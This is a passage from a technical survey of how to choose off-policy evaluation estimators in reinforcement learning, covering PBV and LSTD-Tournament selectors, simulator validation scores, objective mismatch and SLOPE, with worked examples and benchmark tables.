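where Δ′ is the value error one step later. The first term is the mean squared value error, which is what we want to minimize. The other term reflects the familiar problem that an error now can partly cancel an error one step later. In the running example, the rival's errors at B and C are −2.5 and 2.5, so they cancel on average when seen from A. The result is 4.25, exactly the rival's mean squared value error.

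Cancellation distorts this score less than it distorts the squared Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, a candidate that is too high by 1 everywhere has a squared Bellman error of 0.0001 but a score of 0.01 with the ideal critic. If the log reflects the target policy's long-run behavior, the ideal score is between (1 − γ) and (1 + γ) times the mean squared value error. The candidate with the lowest ideal score then has a root mean squared value error at most √199, or about 14, times the smallest among the candidates. For selection by exact Bellman error, the corresponding factor is 199.

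We don't know Δ, but the difference between two candidates is also the difference between their value errors:

Qᵢ − Qⱼ = Δᵢ − Δⱼ

If candidate j is the true Q-function, Δⱼ is zero and the difference is exactly the ideal critic for candidate i, and if j is close to the truth, the difference is close to that critic. The analyst doesn't know which candidate is closest, so PBV tries them all and keeps the worst result.

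#### The quadratic penalty

Writing h for Qᵢ − Qⱼ and h′ for the same difference one step later, the score is

score(Qᵢ) = maxⱼ { |E[h · δᵢ]| − ¼ |E[h · (h − γh′)]| }

In the running example, comparing the rival with the true Q-function gives 4.25 − 4.25/4 = 3.19. The true Q-function scores 0 because its Bellman error is zero and comparing it with itself gives 0.

If one candidate is exactly right, the method works without the subtracted penalty, provided coercivity (explained below) holds. The penalty matters when every candidate is somewhat wrong. Suppose the true Q-function is missing from the running example and there are three candidates:

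| Candidate | A | B | C | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly right | 4.95 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 0 |
| False rival | 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Wildly wrong | 0 | 50 | 40 | 890 | 670 |

Without the penalty, the rival beats the nearly right candidate. The 9.9 comes from comparing the nearly right candidate with the wildly wrong one. They differ by 39.5 at both B and C, so the critic magnifies a Bellman error of only 0.5. The penalty for this comparison is 220, so the comparison has no effect once the penalty is included. Doubling a critic doubles the first term of the score but quadruples the penalty, so distant candidates lose their influence.

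Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the unpenalized version can select a candidate arbitrarily many times worse than the best one, even in an environment with four states. Their proof of PBV's guarantee works with any penalty coefficient between 0 and 1. They use ¼ because it gives the best constant in their bound, so the analyst doesn't have to tune the coefficient.

The published method also compares every candidate with a function that is zero everywhere, although that function can't be selected. This makes each candidate one of the test functions used to evaluate it. The extra comparison doesn't change the penalized scores in the two examples above.

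#### Coercivity

PBV's guarantee depends on a condition called coercivity. If h is the difference between a candidate and the best candidate, and h′ is that difference one step later, then the absolute value of E[h · (h − γh′)] must be at least some fixed fraction κ of E[h²], so that subtracting γh′ doesn't cancel h.

Coercivity can fail even if every state is in the log. Suppose recording usually stops after the first step of the running example, so that 98% of the transitions start in A, 1% in B and 1% in C. Consider a candidate that is too high by 1 at A and by 1.14 at B and C. Its Bellman error is slightly negative at A and large and positive at B and C. If the critic is the candidate's own value error, the product of critic and Bellman error is also slightly negative at A and large and positive at B and C. Transitions from A are so common that the negative products almost exactly offset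 the positive ones. The candidate's PBV score is therefore only about 0.0004, so any noise could make it beat the true Q-function, and the analyst would then report a policy value of 5.5 instead of 4.5. LSTD-Tournament has the same problem, since it gives the candidate a score below 0.001.

Coercivity holds with κ = 1 − γ if the log reflects the target policy's long-run behavior. For other logs, a simple but very strict condition is sufficient. With γ = 0.99, it requires that no state-action pair come up as the target policy's next step more than about 1.02 times as often as it appears in the log. Van der Laan and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is stronger than necessary.

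An analyst can get some idea of κ without knowing the truth. Both E[h · (h − γh′)] and E[h²] are averages over the log, so their ratio is easy to estimate for every pair of candidates. In the example with 98% of the data at A, the ratio for the pair of the false candidate and the true Q-function is almost zero, which would be a clear warning.

When coercivity holds, the selected candidate's root mean squared value error is at most the sum of three terms:

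- the best candidate's value error
- 2/κ times the best candidate's Bellman error
- a noise term that shrinks with the square root of the number of transitions

The noise term grows slowly with the number of candidates, but strongly correlated consecutive transitions count as fewer observations. For a log that reflects the target policy's long-run behavior, the first two terms together are at most about 10 times the best candidate's error when γ = 0.9, and 29 times when γ = 0.99.

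Unlike LSTD-Tournament's guarantee, this one allows for the true Q-function being missing from the candidates. Near-copies don't weaken it either, because κ is a ratio of two averages, and moving the rival 99% of the way toward the true Q-function shrinks both by the same factor.

### Weighting the log to avoid coercivity

Importance-weighted PBV removes the need for coercivity by multiplying every term in both averages by the occupancy ratio. Both averages are then taken over the states and actions that the target policy visits, in the right proportions. Each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, so the next states can't be too overrepresented. At least a fraction 1 − √γ of the squared difference therefore always remains after the subtraction. This fraction is never zero, though it is only 0.5% when γ = 0.99.

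In the example with 98% of the data at A, the correct weights for B and C are 44 times the weight for A. Using these weights raises the false candidate's score from 0.0004 to 0.45, while the true Q-function still scores 0. But most of the false candidate's score now comes from 2% of the log, so a small log could give a very noisy result.

The analyst also has to estimate the occupancy ratio, and the methods for doing this have settings too. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore provide another tournament for choosing among fitted ratios, called adjoint PBV. It tests a balance equation in place of the Bellman equation. The discounted time that the target policy spends at a state-action pair must equal the time from episodes that start there plus the discounted flow from other pairs. For the true ratio w and any critic f, this means

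E[w(s, a) · (f(s, a) − γf(s′, a′))] = (1 − γ)E₀[f(s, a)]

where E₀ averages over starting states and the target policy's first actions. The ideal critic for a candidate ratio is the logarithm of that ratio divided by the true one. As with Q-functions, the method replaces the unknown truth with each of the other candidates and subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between them.

Logarithms are useful here because of a property of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Updating a wrong ratio with the balance equation multiplies its divergence from the true ratio by at most γ. This holds for the logged data as they are, so adjoint PBV needs neither coercivity nor another set of weights. It does assume that the data cover the starting pairs and the target policy's next steps, and that the candidate ratios are bounded and don't differ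 too much from one another.

#### Does this bring back the regress?

Choosing a Q-function this way requires an occupancy ratio, which must itself be chosen. In theory, only this one extra step is needed, because choosing the ratio requires only held-out transitions and a sample of starting states. However, the resulting guarantee is weaker. The bound multiplies errors in the ratio by (1 − γ)^(−3/2), which is 1,000 when γ = 0.99.

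In practice, the method still has some settings of its own to choose, because fitted ratios can be so extreme that they need stabilizing. In their experiments, van der Laan and colleagues discarded ratios whose effective sample size was below 5% of the data and capped the rest at 50. They also tempered the selected ratio by raising it to the power 1/T. T = 1 leaves the ratio unchanged, and a very large T makes all the weights nearly equal, which turns the method back into unweighted PBV.

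The best T varied from test to test. On the main set of Hopper problems, the average error in the policy value was 5.50 with T = 1, 3.47 with T = 2, 2.31 with T = 5 and 1.78 with no weighting. On Hopper logs that included some of the target policy's episodes, T = 5 was better than T = 2 with 3,200 transitions but worse with 51,200. The theory doesn't determine T, so an analyst would have to rely on a default.

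A more accurate occupancy ratio doesn't always lead to a better choice of Q-function either. Van der Laan and colleagues built 18 Hopper problems in which they could calculate the true ratio, and compared adjoint PBV with their adaptation of LSTD-Tournament to ratios. Adjoint PBV chose more accurate ratios by all four measures for each of three sets of candidates. Yet on the main Hopper problems, weighting with the ratios it chose gave an average policy-value error of 2.31, compared with 1.90 for the adapted LSTD-Tournament. Without tempering, the errors were 5.50 for adjoint PBV and 3.32 for the adapted LSTD-Tournament.

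Adding candidates didn't always help. With 56 candidate ratios from DualDICE, an established method, adjoint PBV's average error in estimating the weighted reward was 0.27. When the researchers added 56 ratios from another method, the error rose to 0.41.

### The 2025 Hopper results

Liu and colleagues tested LSTD-Tournament alongside BVFT on their noisy versions of Hopper, varying either the gravity or the amount of noise. In the main test, the candidate Q-functions came from 15 simulators, one of which was the true environment. Each selector chose a Q-function for each of ten target policies.

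LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable selector overall. Other selectors sometimes beat it, but each of them failed badly when the true environment changed. LSTD-Tournament also generally outperformed selectors with access to the candidate simulators, which surprised the researchers because those selectors had more information.

When the behavior policy was very different from the target policies, no selector did well throughout. LSTD-Tournament was still more reliable than the others, but in one environment it was worse than choosing at random. A separate test used logs that mixed data from the target policy and a very different policy in varying proportions. Most selectors got worse as the share of target-policy data fell.

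In another experiment on near-copies, the researchers offered three candidates each time: the true environment and two neighbors at equal distances on either side. The selectors' errors were small when the neighbors were very close or very distant, and largest in between. Very similar candidates are hard to tell apart, but confusing them does little harm. The weak guarantee for near-copies therefore overstates the practical danger when all the candidates are close to the truth. The danger can still be real when candidates share a large part but differ in an important way, as the example with the dominant shared term shows.

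### The 2026 comparison

Van der Laan and colleagues reused the Hopper data and added DeepOPE, a benchmark with target policies for four MuJoCo tasks. For each task they used 11 target policies and five logs of different quality, which gave 220 cases. In each case they trained 60 Q-functions with FQE, varying the network, the learning rate and the length of training.

The table shows the average absolute error of the chosen policy value with 3,200 validation transitions. The Hopper errors are in units of reward, and the DeepOPE errors are fractions of the range between the task's lowest and highest true policy values.

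| Selector | Hopper, main (60 cases) | Hopper, poor coverage (60) | Hopper, five candidates (36) | DeepOPE (220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBV, unweighted | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| PBV, weighted (T = 5) | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, original | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalized | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

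All four tournaments beat squared TD error in every column. This is the clearest result, and the theory predicts it for noisy environments such as these versions of Hopper.

The differences among the tournaments are less certain. On the main Hopper problems, unweighted PBV's advantage over the original LSTD-Tournament is 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.15. With poor coverage, its advantage is 1.24, but the interval includes zero. Most of that advantage also depends on the comparison with the zero function, since PBV's error rises from 5.26 to 6.33 without that comparison.

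Removing the penalty increased unweighted PBV's average error by 21% on the main Hopper problems and by 52% on those with five candidates, but reduced it by 1.6% on DeepOPE. The DeepOPE result is a little surprising, because FQE candidates are never exactly right, which is the situation the penalty is meant for.

The results don't show which version of LSTD-Tournament to use. The normalized version, which Liu and colleagues chose for their main experiments, did worse than the original on the two larger Hopper sets but better on the problems with five candidates. The analyst therefore still has this one choice to make, but it is much smaller than choosing a network for FQE.

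Weighting looked more useful when the log included the target policy's own behavior. In another Hopper test, each logged episode followed one of ten policies, chosen at random, and each of the ten served in turn as the target policy. With 51,200 validation transitions, the average error was 11.9 for weighted PBV with T = 5, 16.7 for unweighted PBV, 14.6 and 16.9 for the two versions of LSTD-Tournament, and 98 for squared TD error. With 3,200 transitions the order was similar, but the interval for the difference between weighted and unweighted PBV included zero.

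#### What the DeepOPE error means

An error of 0.6 on DeepOPE means that the chosen estimate was off, on average, by 60% of the gap between the values of the worst and best target policies. This is very large, because someone who knew only those two values could always guess the midpoint and never be off by more than 50%. The tournaments improved on squared TD error, but the value estimates they selected were still too inaccurate for most purposes.

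Increasing the validation data from 3,200 to 51,200 transitions barely changed the error of unweighted PBV (0.599 to 0.601) or of the other tournaments. Noise in the scores is therefore not the main cause of the error.

Coverage probably matters much more. Van der Laan and colleagues repeated the test on the same four tasks with logs in which each episode followed one of the 11 target policies, chosen at random, so about one episode in 11 came from the policy under evaluation. On a fresh validation sample from these logs, the tournaments' average errors were between 0.08 and 0.10 of the range.

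The better logs could have helped by giving FQE more relevant data, which probably made the candidates more accurate, and by letting the selectors check the candidates in the states that mattered. The average errors alone don't show how much each effect contributed. If all 60 candidates were poor on the original logs, even a perfect selector would have made a large error. The four tournaments' errors differed by only about 0.01 on the original DeepOPE logs, while changing the logs reduced the error by about 0.5.

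## Why a simulator that fits held-out data can misjudge a policy

The tournaments work with any Q-function, including one computed by running the target policy inside a simulator. Simulators can also be tested more directly, because they predict the next state, which the log records. An analyst can hold out some logged transitions, run each candidate simulator from the same states and actions, and keep the one whose predicted next states come closest to the recorded ones.

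This resembles ordinary validation, but a simulator can beat the true environment on this test and still give a badly wrong policy value.

### Distance scores penalize randomness

Suppose the next state is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the reward is the square of that state. The reward is then always 1, so a one-step policy has value 1.

The true simulator also produces +1 or −1, but its draws are independent of the log. Half the time its draw matches the logged state, and half the time it is off by 2, so its mean squared distance is 2. A simulator that always predicts 0 is always off by 1, so its mean squared distance is 1. This simulator scores better than the true one, but it estimates the policy's value as 0 instead of 1.

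More data would not change the result. If s′ is the logged next state and s̃ the simulated one, then

E[(s̃ − s′)²] = (E[s̃] − E[s′])² + Var(s′) + Var(s̃)

The score penalizes a simulator for its own randomness, even when that randomness is correct, because the variance of the simulated next state differs between candidates while the variance of the real one is the same for all of them. Liu and colleagues describe this as a version of the double sampling problem. Averaging many simulated draws before comparing them with the log removes the penalty, but then both simulators predict 0 and tie. The score now measures only how well a simulator predicts the average next state, while the reward depends on the spread.

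In the noisy Hopper tests, this score did poorly when the true environment was very noisy. It did much better on logs with poor coverage when the candidates differed only in gravity, probably because those candidates were equally noisy and so had similar penalties. When the candidates differed in noise, the score failed badly on such logs too.

The analyst must also choose how to measure the distance between a simulator's predictions and the held-out data. Suppose one simulator of a patient is off by 3 mmHg in blood pressure and exact in temperature, while another is exact in blood pressure and off by 1°C. The squared errors are 9 and 1, so the second simulator appears to fit better. If we divide each error by a typical spread of 15 mmHg or 0.5°C before squaring, the squared errors become 0.04 and 4, and the first appears to fit better. The log doesn't determine which scale is right for estimating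 a policy's value.

### When likelihood solves the problem

Likelihood avoids both difficulties. It scores a simulator by the probability the simulator gives each logged next state, usually by averaging the log probabilities. In the example, the true simulator gives every logged state a probability of 1/2, so its average score is −0.69. The simulator that always predicts 0 gives every logged state a probability of zero, so its score is minus infinity.

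With enough data, no simulator has a higher log-likelihood than the true one. Any other simulator's expected log-likelihood is lower by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of next states and the simulator's distribution. The environment's randomness lowers every simulator's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Likelihood also has a theoretical link to policy value, which Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, sets out. If a simulator has the right rewards but uses transition probabilities P instead of the true P\*, the error in its policy value is at most

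V / (1 − γ) · E[‖P − P\*‖₁]

V is the largest possible value, and ‖P − P\*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The average is over the states and actions that the target policy visits. A small divergence guarantees a small difference in probabilities and so a small value error. But with γ = 0.9, this argument guarantees an error below 10% of V only if the average divergence is below about 0.00005.

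Many simulators can't supply a likelihood. A complex simulator may add random disturbances at several stages and produce a next state without computing its probability. Estimating that probability would require another model with its own settings. Likelihood also can't distinguish a deterministic simulator that misses every position by a millimeter from one that is completely wrong, because both give the logged states a probability of zero.

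If a simulator can only produce draws, the energy score removes the penalty for randomness. It is the average unsquared distance between simulated and logged states, minus half the average distance between two independent simulated states, and lower is better. The true simulator then scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, while the simulator that always predicts 0 scores 1. The score still depends on the units of measurement.

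The distance between the predicted and actual next states can be a reasonable score if the environment is deterministic and the simulator's value function is smooth. If states a distance d apart differ in value by at most Ld, then a prediction that is off by d changes the next state's value by at most Ld. Jiang suggests this may be why distance-based training sometimes works even with images. The analyst can examine this smoothness because it is a property of the simulator, not the unknown environment.

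### Scoring predicted rewards instead of states

Comparing rewards is another way to avoid measuring distances between states. MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, popularized a training loss of this kind. In Jiang's simplified version, the analyst replays the logged actions inside the simulator and compares the predicted rewards with the logged ones.

This score has the same bias. Suppose the first action leads to A or C with equal probability. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, and in C these rewards are swapped. A false simulator always leads to B, where both actions give 1/2. If the logged actions are random, the true simulator predicts rewards of 0 or 1 independently of the logged rewards, so its mean squared error is 1/2. The false simulator always predicts 1/2, so its error is only 1/4. A policy that goes left in A and right in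 C has a true value of 1, but the false simulator estimates it as 1/2.

*λ-models* (2023) shows that MuZero's joint training of a model and a value function is biased in stochastic environments, even when the model class includes the true environment. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to a wider family of losses designed to produce accurate values, and proposes corrections.

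The bias disappears in deterministic environments, but the score may then need an enormous log to expose a false simulator. In Jiang's second example, the reward depends only on the last action. A false simulator predicts the same rewards as the real environment except when every action is "right", in which case it predicts 100 instead of 0. If the logged actions are random and episodes last 20 steps, about one episode in a million reveals the mistake. No occupancy ratio exceeds 2, so coverage is good by the usual measure. Next-state likelihood would expose the false simulator quickly, because the simulator moves to states that the real environment never reaches.

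### Good fit in the wrong place

Even an unbiased score averages a simulator's errors over the behavior policy's data, while the policy value depends on its errors where the target policy goes. A reward predictor for a single treatment decision shows the difference. Suppose the target policy always gives the new treatment:

| | Share of log | True average reward | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
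| Standard treatment | 90% | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| New treatment | 10% | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Mean squared error on the log | | | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Estimated value of the target policy | | 8 | 5 | 8 |

The errors exclude the noise in individual rewards, which would add the same amount to both. Predictor 1 fits the held-out data better because it is exact for the common treatment, but it wrongly estimates the target policy's value as 5, while Predictor 2 estimates it exactly.

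A predictor that was exact for both treatments would win however we weighted the patients. The weighting matters when every candidate is wrong somewhere.

The standard remedy is to multiply each held-out squared error by its importance weight, as Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller described in 2007. The weight is 10 for the new treatment and 0 for the standard one, so the errors become 9 for Predictor 1 and 0 for Predictor 2.

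This weighting increases variance. Of 1,000 held-out patients, only the 100 or so who had the new treatment count. If 1% of patients had it, the comparison would use only about 10 people, each with a weight of 100. With sequences of decisions, the analyst needs either an estimate of the occupancy ratio or a product of action ratios, which brings back the variance of importance sampling.

#### Selection without sample splitting

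Holding out data also means choosing settings with a smaller training set. In ten-fold cross-validation, an analyst scores models trained on 90% of the data, then usually retrains the chosen one on all of it. When there are about as many features as observations, the extra 10% can change which settings are best.

*High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction* (Jain, Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) estimates the reweighted error of the full-data model from its own training data. Training error is normally too low because each observation pulls the model's prediction toward itself. The method calculates this pull from the record of the training run and removes it from each prediction, using a correction from statistical physics. It then computes the reweighted error at several points during training and keeps the model with the lowest error.

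The chosen stopping point is provably nearly the best available as the numbers of observations and features grow together. The proof covers single decisions with normally distributed features and requires known behavior probabilities that don't depend on those features, as in a simple randomized trial.

In simulations with 2,048 features and 4,096 observations, the correction estimated the reweighted error with a typical error of 0.081, compared with 0.154 for ten-fold cross-validation. The chosen models' excess prediction error was 0.0025 with the correction, 0.0082 with cross-validation and about 0.59 with uncorrected training error. In a separate test, even with the correction applied, reweighting reduced the selected model's prediction error by 0.031 to 0.033 for target policies that didn't choose actions uniformly.

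The method currently only determines when to stop training, so analysts still have to hold out data to compare different kinds of model or simulators of long episodes.

### Accurate predictions and accurate values

Jain and colleagues show that the squared error in the policy value is at most the reweighted prediction error, so a very low prediction error is reassuring. But the predictor with the lowest prediction error may not give the most accurate policy value. Suppose one predictor is 2 too high for half of the target policy's cases and 2 too low for the rest. Its mean squared error is 4, but its policy value is exact because the errors cancel. A predictor that is 1 too high everywhere has a mean squared error of only 1, but its policy value is 1 too high.

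In longer problems, errors in the simulator's transitions matter only if they change the value of what follows. A driving simulator could draw every cloud wrongly and still give the right policy value, but a small error in braking distance could make the estimate badly wrong.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether learned models that fit data better also lead to higher reward when a planning algorithm uses them to choose actions. They trained 1,000 models of CartPole and 2,400 of HalfCheetah, and compared each model's likelihood on several datasets with the reward the planner earned using it. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert behavior tended to lead to higher reward, but likelihood on data representing the whole range of states and actions had no clear relationship with reward.

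They also took a good CartPole model and changed only the last layer of its network, about 1% of the parameters, searching for a version that led to less reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. Models with nearly identical fit can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are.

As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to transitions near an expert's path. This improved results with small training sets, but an analyst often doesn't know the expert's path in advance. A later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), reviews many other attempts to train models for the decisions they support.

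This evidence is indirect for OPE because a planner can seek out and exploit a model's mistakes, whereas a fixed target policy can't. But recent work on evaluating robot policies supports the same conclusion. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 324,000 short simulated video segments joined into full episodes. Human annotators compared the episodes with real robot runs, judging separately whether the outcome was right and whether the video looked right. The best simulators for evaluation followed the robot's actions faithfully over long periods, but didn't necessarily produce the most realistic images.

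#### A wrong simulator can still rank policies

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, argue the opposite for policy selection, where errors shared by all policies do no harm. They tested 45 policies on each of two simulated movement tasks, using a learned simulator trained on 500,000 transitions. On the walking task, true returns ranged from 24 to 171 and simulated returns from 25 to 136, but their rank correlation was still 0.80. On the running task, it was 0.96. In both tasks, picking the policy with the highest simulated return gave a better policy than picking by FQE.

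The errors were no longer shared after further training. When Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per task a little longer inside the simulator, the policies' real returns fell by 22 and 29 points on average.

Selecting an estimator requires accurate policy values as well as a good ranking, and *Beckmann World Models* (2026) evaluates its video simulator on both. On a block-pushing task with seven policies, the simulator's average error in the policy score was 0.010, compared with 0.020 and 0.031 for two versions of an earlier simulator.

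#### FQE's training loss

The same distinction applies to Q-functions. FQE often produces accurate values, but its training loss may still be a poor validation score. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on the MuJoCo tasks by training 60 Q-functions per task on logs with different amounts of noise. The table shows how strongly two scores correlated with value error on held-out data at noise level 0.1. A useful score would have a correlation near 1.

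| Task | Bellman error | FQE training loss |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Hopper | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Ant | −0.60 | −0.59 |
| Humanoid | 0.20 | 0.21 |

FQE's loss and the Bellman error are almost interchangeable as scores for a Q-function. On Walker2d and Ant, a lower FQE loss even went with a higher value error. A low loss shows only that FQE fits its own targets closely. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that FQE trains a Q-function better than minimizing Bellman error does, but that its loss is no better for scoring one.

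### Comparing simulators through their values

Liu and colleagues propose two selectors that compare simulators by the values they imply rather than the states they predict. Both selectors estimate the Bellman error of the Q-function that each simulator produces. Liu and colleagues accept Fujimoto and colleagues' criticism of Bellman error, but argue that no clearly better alternative exists and that its failures often come from poor coverage, which would make any method fail.

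Estimating the Bellman error by regression normally requires the analyst to choose a class of functions, but here the candidate simulators provide one. Let Qᵢ be the Q-function from simulator i. Computing its Bellman error requires the average of r + γQᵢ(s′, a′) over the real environment's next states. Each simulator j provides an estimate of that average, gᵢⱼ. With m simulators, these estimates form a class of m functions, which must contain the correct one if one of the simulators is the true environment.

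**The regression-based selector** finds, for each simulator i, the function gᵢⱼ that best predicts the logged targets. It then scores the simulator by the mean squared difference between that function and Qᵢ, and picks the simulator with the lowest score.

In the running example, suppose a false simulator has all the rewards right but moves from A to B only a third of the time. Its value for A is 0.9 × 10/3 = 3. The true simulator predicts an average target of 4.5 at A, and the false one predicts 3. Because 4.5 fits the logged targets better, the selector uses it as the correct average. The true simulator's value matches this average exactly, and the false simulator's value is 1.5 too low.

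**The sign-flip selector** estimates the average absolute Bellman error. If we knew where a candidate's Bellman error was negative, we could flip the sign of the TD errors there and average them all. The signs would act as a critic, so the noise would cancel. We don't know the signs, but each gᵢⱼ gives a possible set, the signs of Qᵢ − gᵢⱼ. The selector computes the average for every set and keeps the largest. The true simulator gives the correct signs, and no other set can give a larger average, apart from sampling noise.

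At A, the false simulator's TD errors are −6 and 3, which average −1.5. This value is too low according to the true simulator, so the selector flips the sign and gets 1.5. The true simulator's own TD errors average zero whichever signs we use.

#### The guarantees and the results

If the true environment is among the m candidates, then with n logged transitions and probability at least 1 − δ, the regression-based selector's error in the policy value is at most

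V / (1 − γ) · √(152 C ln(4m/δ) / n)

C is the average occupancy ratio over the states and actions that the target policy visits. With two candidates, C = 1, V = 10 and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing an error below 1 with 95% probability takes about 8 million transitions. This bound is still loose, but LSTD-Tournament's guarantee required about two billion transitions in the running example. Unlike that guarantee, this bound doesn't weaken when two candidates are nearly identical.

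The sign-flip selector has a similar guarantee that depends on the largest occupancy ratio instead of the average, so a single badly covered state can spoil it. (The published bound omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) that appears in its proof.)

Both selectors require a lot of simulation. To compute gᵢⱼ at a logged state and action, the analyst runs simulator j for one step, then switches to simulator i for the rest of the episode. With 3,200 transitions and 128 simulated episodes per average, five candidates need about 10 million episodes per target policy, and 15 candidates need about 92 million. The simulators must also be able to start from any logged state, which may be impossible if the log omits part of the state.

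Liu and colleagues tested the selectors on Hopper with five candidates, including the true environment. As they expected, the selectors mostly did better than the distance score in cases where that score failed badly. But the selectors generally did worse than the simpler LSTD-Tournament, possibly because even a reliable estimate of the Bellman error can predict the value error poorly.

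## Choosing among estimators by their estimated error

The selectors described so far compare Q-functions or simulators. Importance sampling produces only a number, which can't be tested against the Bellman equation or logged next states. To choose between two clipping levels, or between importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator, an analyst can try to estimate how far each result is likely to be from the true policy value. Most research on estimating this error concerns one-step problems, in which the policy picks one action for each case and receives a reward.

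The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error over all the logs that the behavior policy could have produced. For an estimate v̂,

E[(v̂ − J(π))²] = (E[v̂] − J(π))² + Var(v̂)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. We can estimate the variance from the log alone. If an estimator averages one number per record, its variance is the variance of those numbers divided by the number of records. The bias is hard to estimate because it depends on J(π), the unknown true policy value.

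Suppose an online shop wants to evaluate a policy that shows every visitor a new product. The behavior policy showed it to a random 1% of visitors, and 30% of the visitors who see it buy it. If a purchase is a reward of 1, the policy value is 0.3. Importance sampling gives a weight of 100 to each visitor who saw the product. Clipping the weights at 50 halves the estimate, which makes it 0.15 too low on average but cuts its variance to a quarter.

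| Visitors in the log | Mean squared error, unclipped | Mean squared error, clipped at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.299 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

Clipping is better for small logs and worse for large ones. To find out which case applies, the analyst could estimate the bias by subtracting the unclipped estimate from the clipped one. The result is right on average, but with 100 visitors its standard deviation is 0.27, almost twice the size of the bias. The regress recurs because, as Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020) write in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, "estimating the error of a method is itself an off-policy evaluation problem".

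### Stopping when the estimates disagree

Su and colleagues' selector, SLOPE, adapts a method that the statistician Oleg Lepski developed for choosing how much to smooth data. The analyst orders the candidates so that the bias grows and the noise shrinks from each one to the next. For clipping, the order runs from no clipping to the heaviest clipping. SLOPE doesn't estimate the biases, and the analyst doesn't need to know their size as long as they never decrease along the order.

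SLOPE puts an interval around each estimate to allow for noise, then works through the list. Suppose there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Estimate | Interval | Values shared by all intervals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ± 6 | 4 to 16 | 4 to 16 |
| 2 | 8 ± 3 | 5 to 11 | 5 to 11 |
| 3 | 3 ± 1 | 2 to 4 | None |

SLOPE selects the second candidate and reports 8. Any policy value from 5 to 11 is consistent with both the first and second estimates, and the second is less noisy. No policy value is consistent with all three, so at least one must be noticeably biased, and the order implies that the third has the most bias.

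The exact rule uses a noise bound cᵢ for each candidate, chosen so that with high probability every estimate is within cᵢ of its own long-run average. The interval for candidate i runs from v̂ᵢ − 2cᵢ to v̂ᵢ + 2cᵢ, and SLOPE selects the largest i for which the first i intervals all share a point. Doubling cᵢ leaves room for a bias as large as the noise bound. In the example, the noise bounds are 3, 1.5 and 0.5.

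The guarantee also involves a bias bound bᵢ for each candidate, which the analyst doesn't need to know. These bounds must not decrease along the order. The noise bounds must not increase, and each must be at least κ times the one before. If the noise bounds all hold with probability 1 − δ, then with the same probability the selected estimate v̂ satisfies

|v̂ − J(π)| ≤ 6(1 + 1/κ) · minᵢ (bᵢ + cᵢ)

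To see why, let k be the last candidate whose bias bound is no larger than its noise bound. The first k intervals all contain the policy value, so SLOPE can't stop before k. If it goes further, the interval it selects still overlaps candidate k's, so the selected estimate is within 6cₖ of the policy value. The candidates after k can't have a much better error bound than k, because their bias bounds are above κcₖ.

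This is an oracle inequality, although it compares the selected estimate's error with the best error bound, not with the smallest actual error. The multiplier on that bound is large. In the example, κ is 1/3, so the multiplier is 24. If the biases were 0, 1 and 5, the lowest sum of bias and noise would be 2.5, and the guarantee would allow an error of 60.

SLOPE did much better than this in experiments. Su and colleagues used it to choose among seven kernel bandwidths in one-step problems with continuous actions, and overall it was more accurate than any fixed bandwidth. They also used it to choose when to switch from importance weights to a learned value model in episodes of several steps. Across 106 conditions, it was significantly more accurate than MAGIC in 25% and significantly less accurate in 16%. In a 22-step problem designed so that the model was wrong only about the first two steps,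 SLOPE switched after two steps in about 90% of runs with 500 episodes.

SLOPE relies on the ordering assumption in place of the ground truth, and that assumption can't be confirmed from the log. If the true policy value in the three-candidate example were 3, and the first two estimates were too high because someone recorded the behavior policy's probabilities incorrectly, SLOPE would still select 8.

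Estimators of different kinds may have no natural order. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2024) used SLOPE to choose among importance sampling, a doubly robust estimator and a reward model, in that order. In one set of tests, the doubly robust estimator was often poor, but SLOPE mostly chose it anyway. Importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator are both unbiased, so their intervals usually overlap, and SLOPE then moves on to the second without checking that it is less noisy.

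The width of the intervals is also a setting, and narrower intervals make SLOPE stop earlier. Su and colleagues used two standard deviations as the noise bound, so each interval extends four standard deviations in each direction. Cief and colleagues used intervals half as wide.

### Taking the truth from part of the log

When a log combines data from several behavior policies, an analyst can treat one of them as the target policy. The average of that policy's logged rewards is an unbiased estimate of its value. The analyst runs each estimator on the other policies' data and checks which comes closest to that average. However, the estimator that works best for this policy may not work best for the actual target policy.

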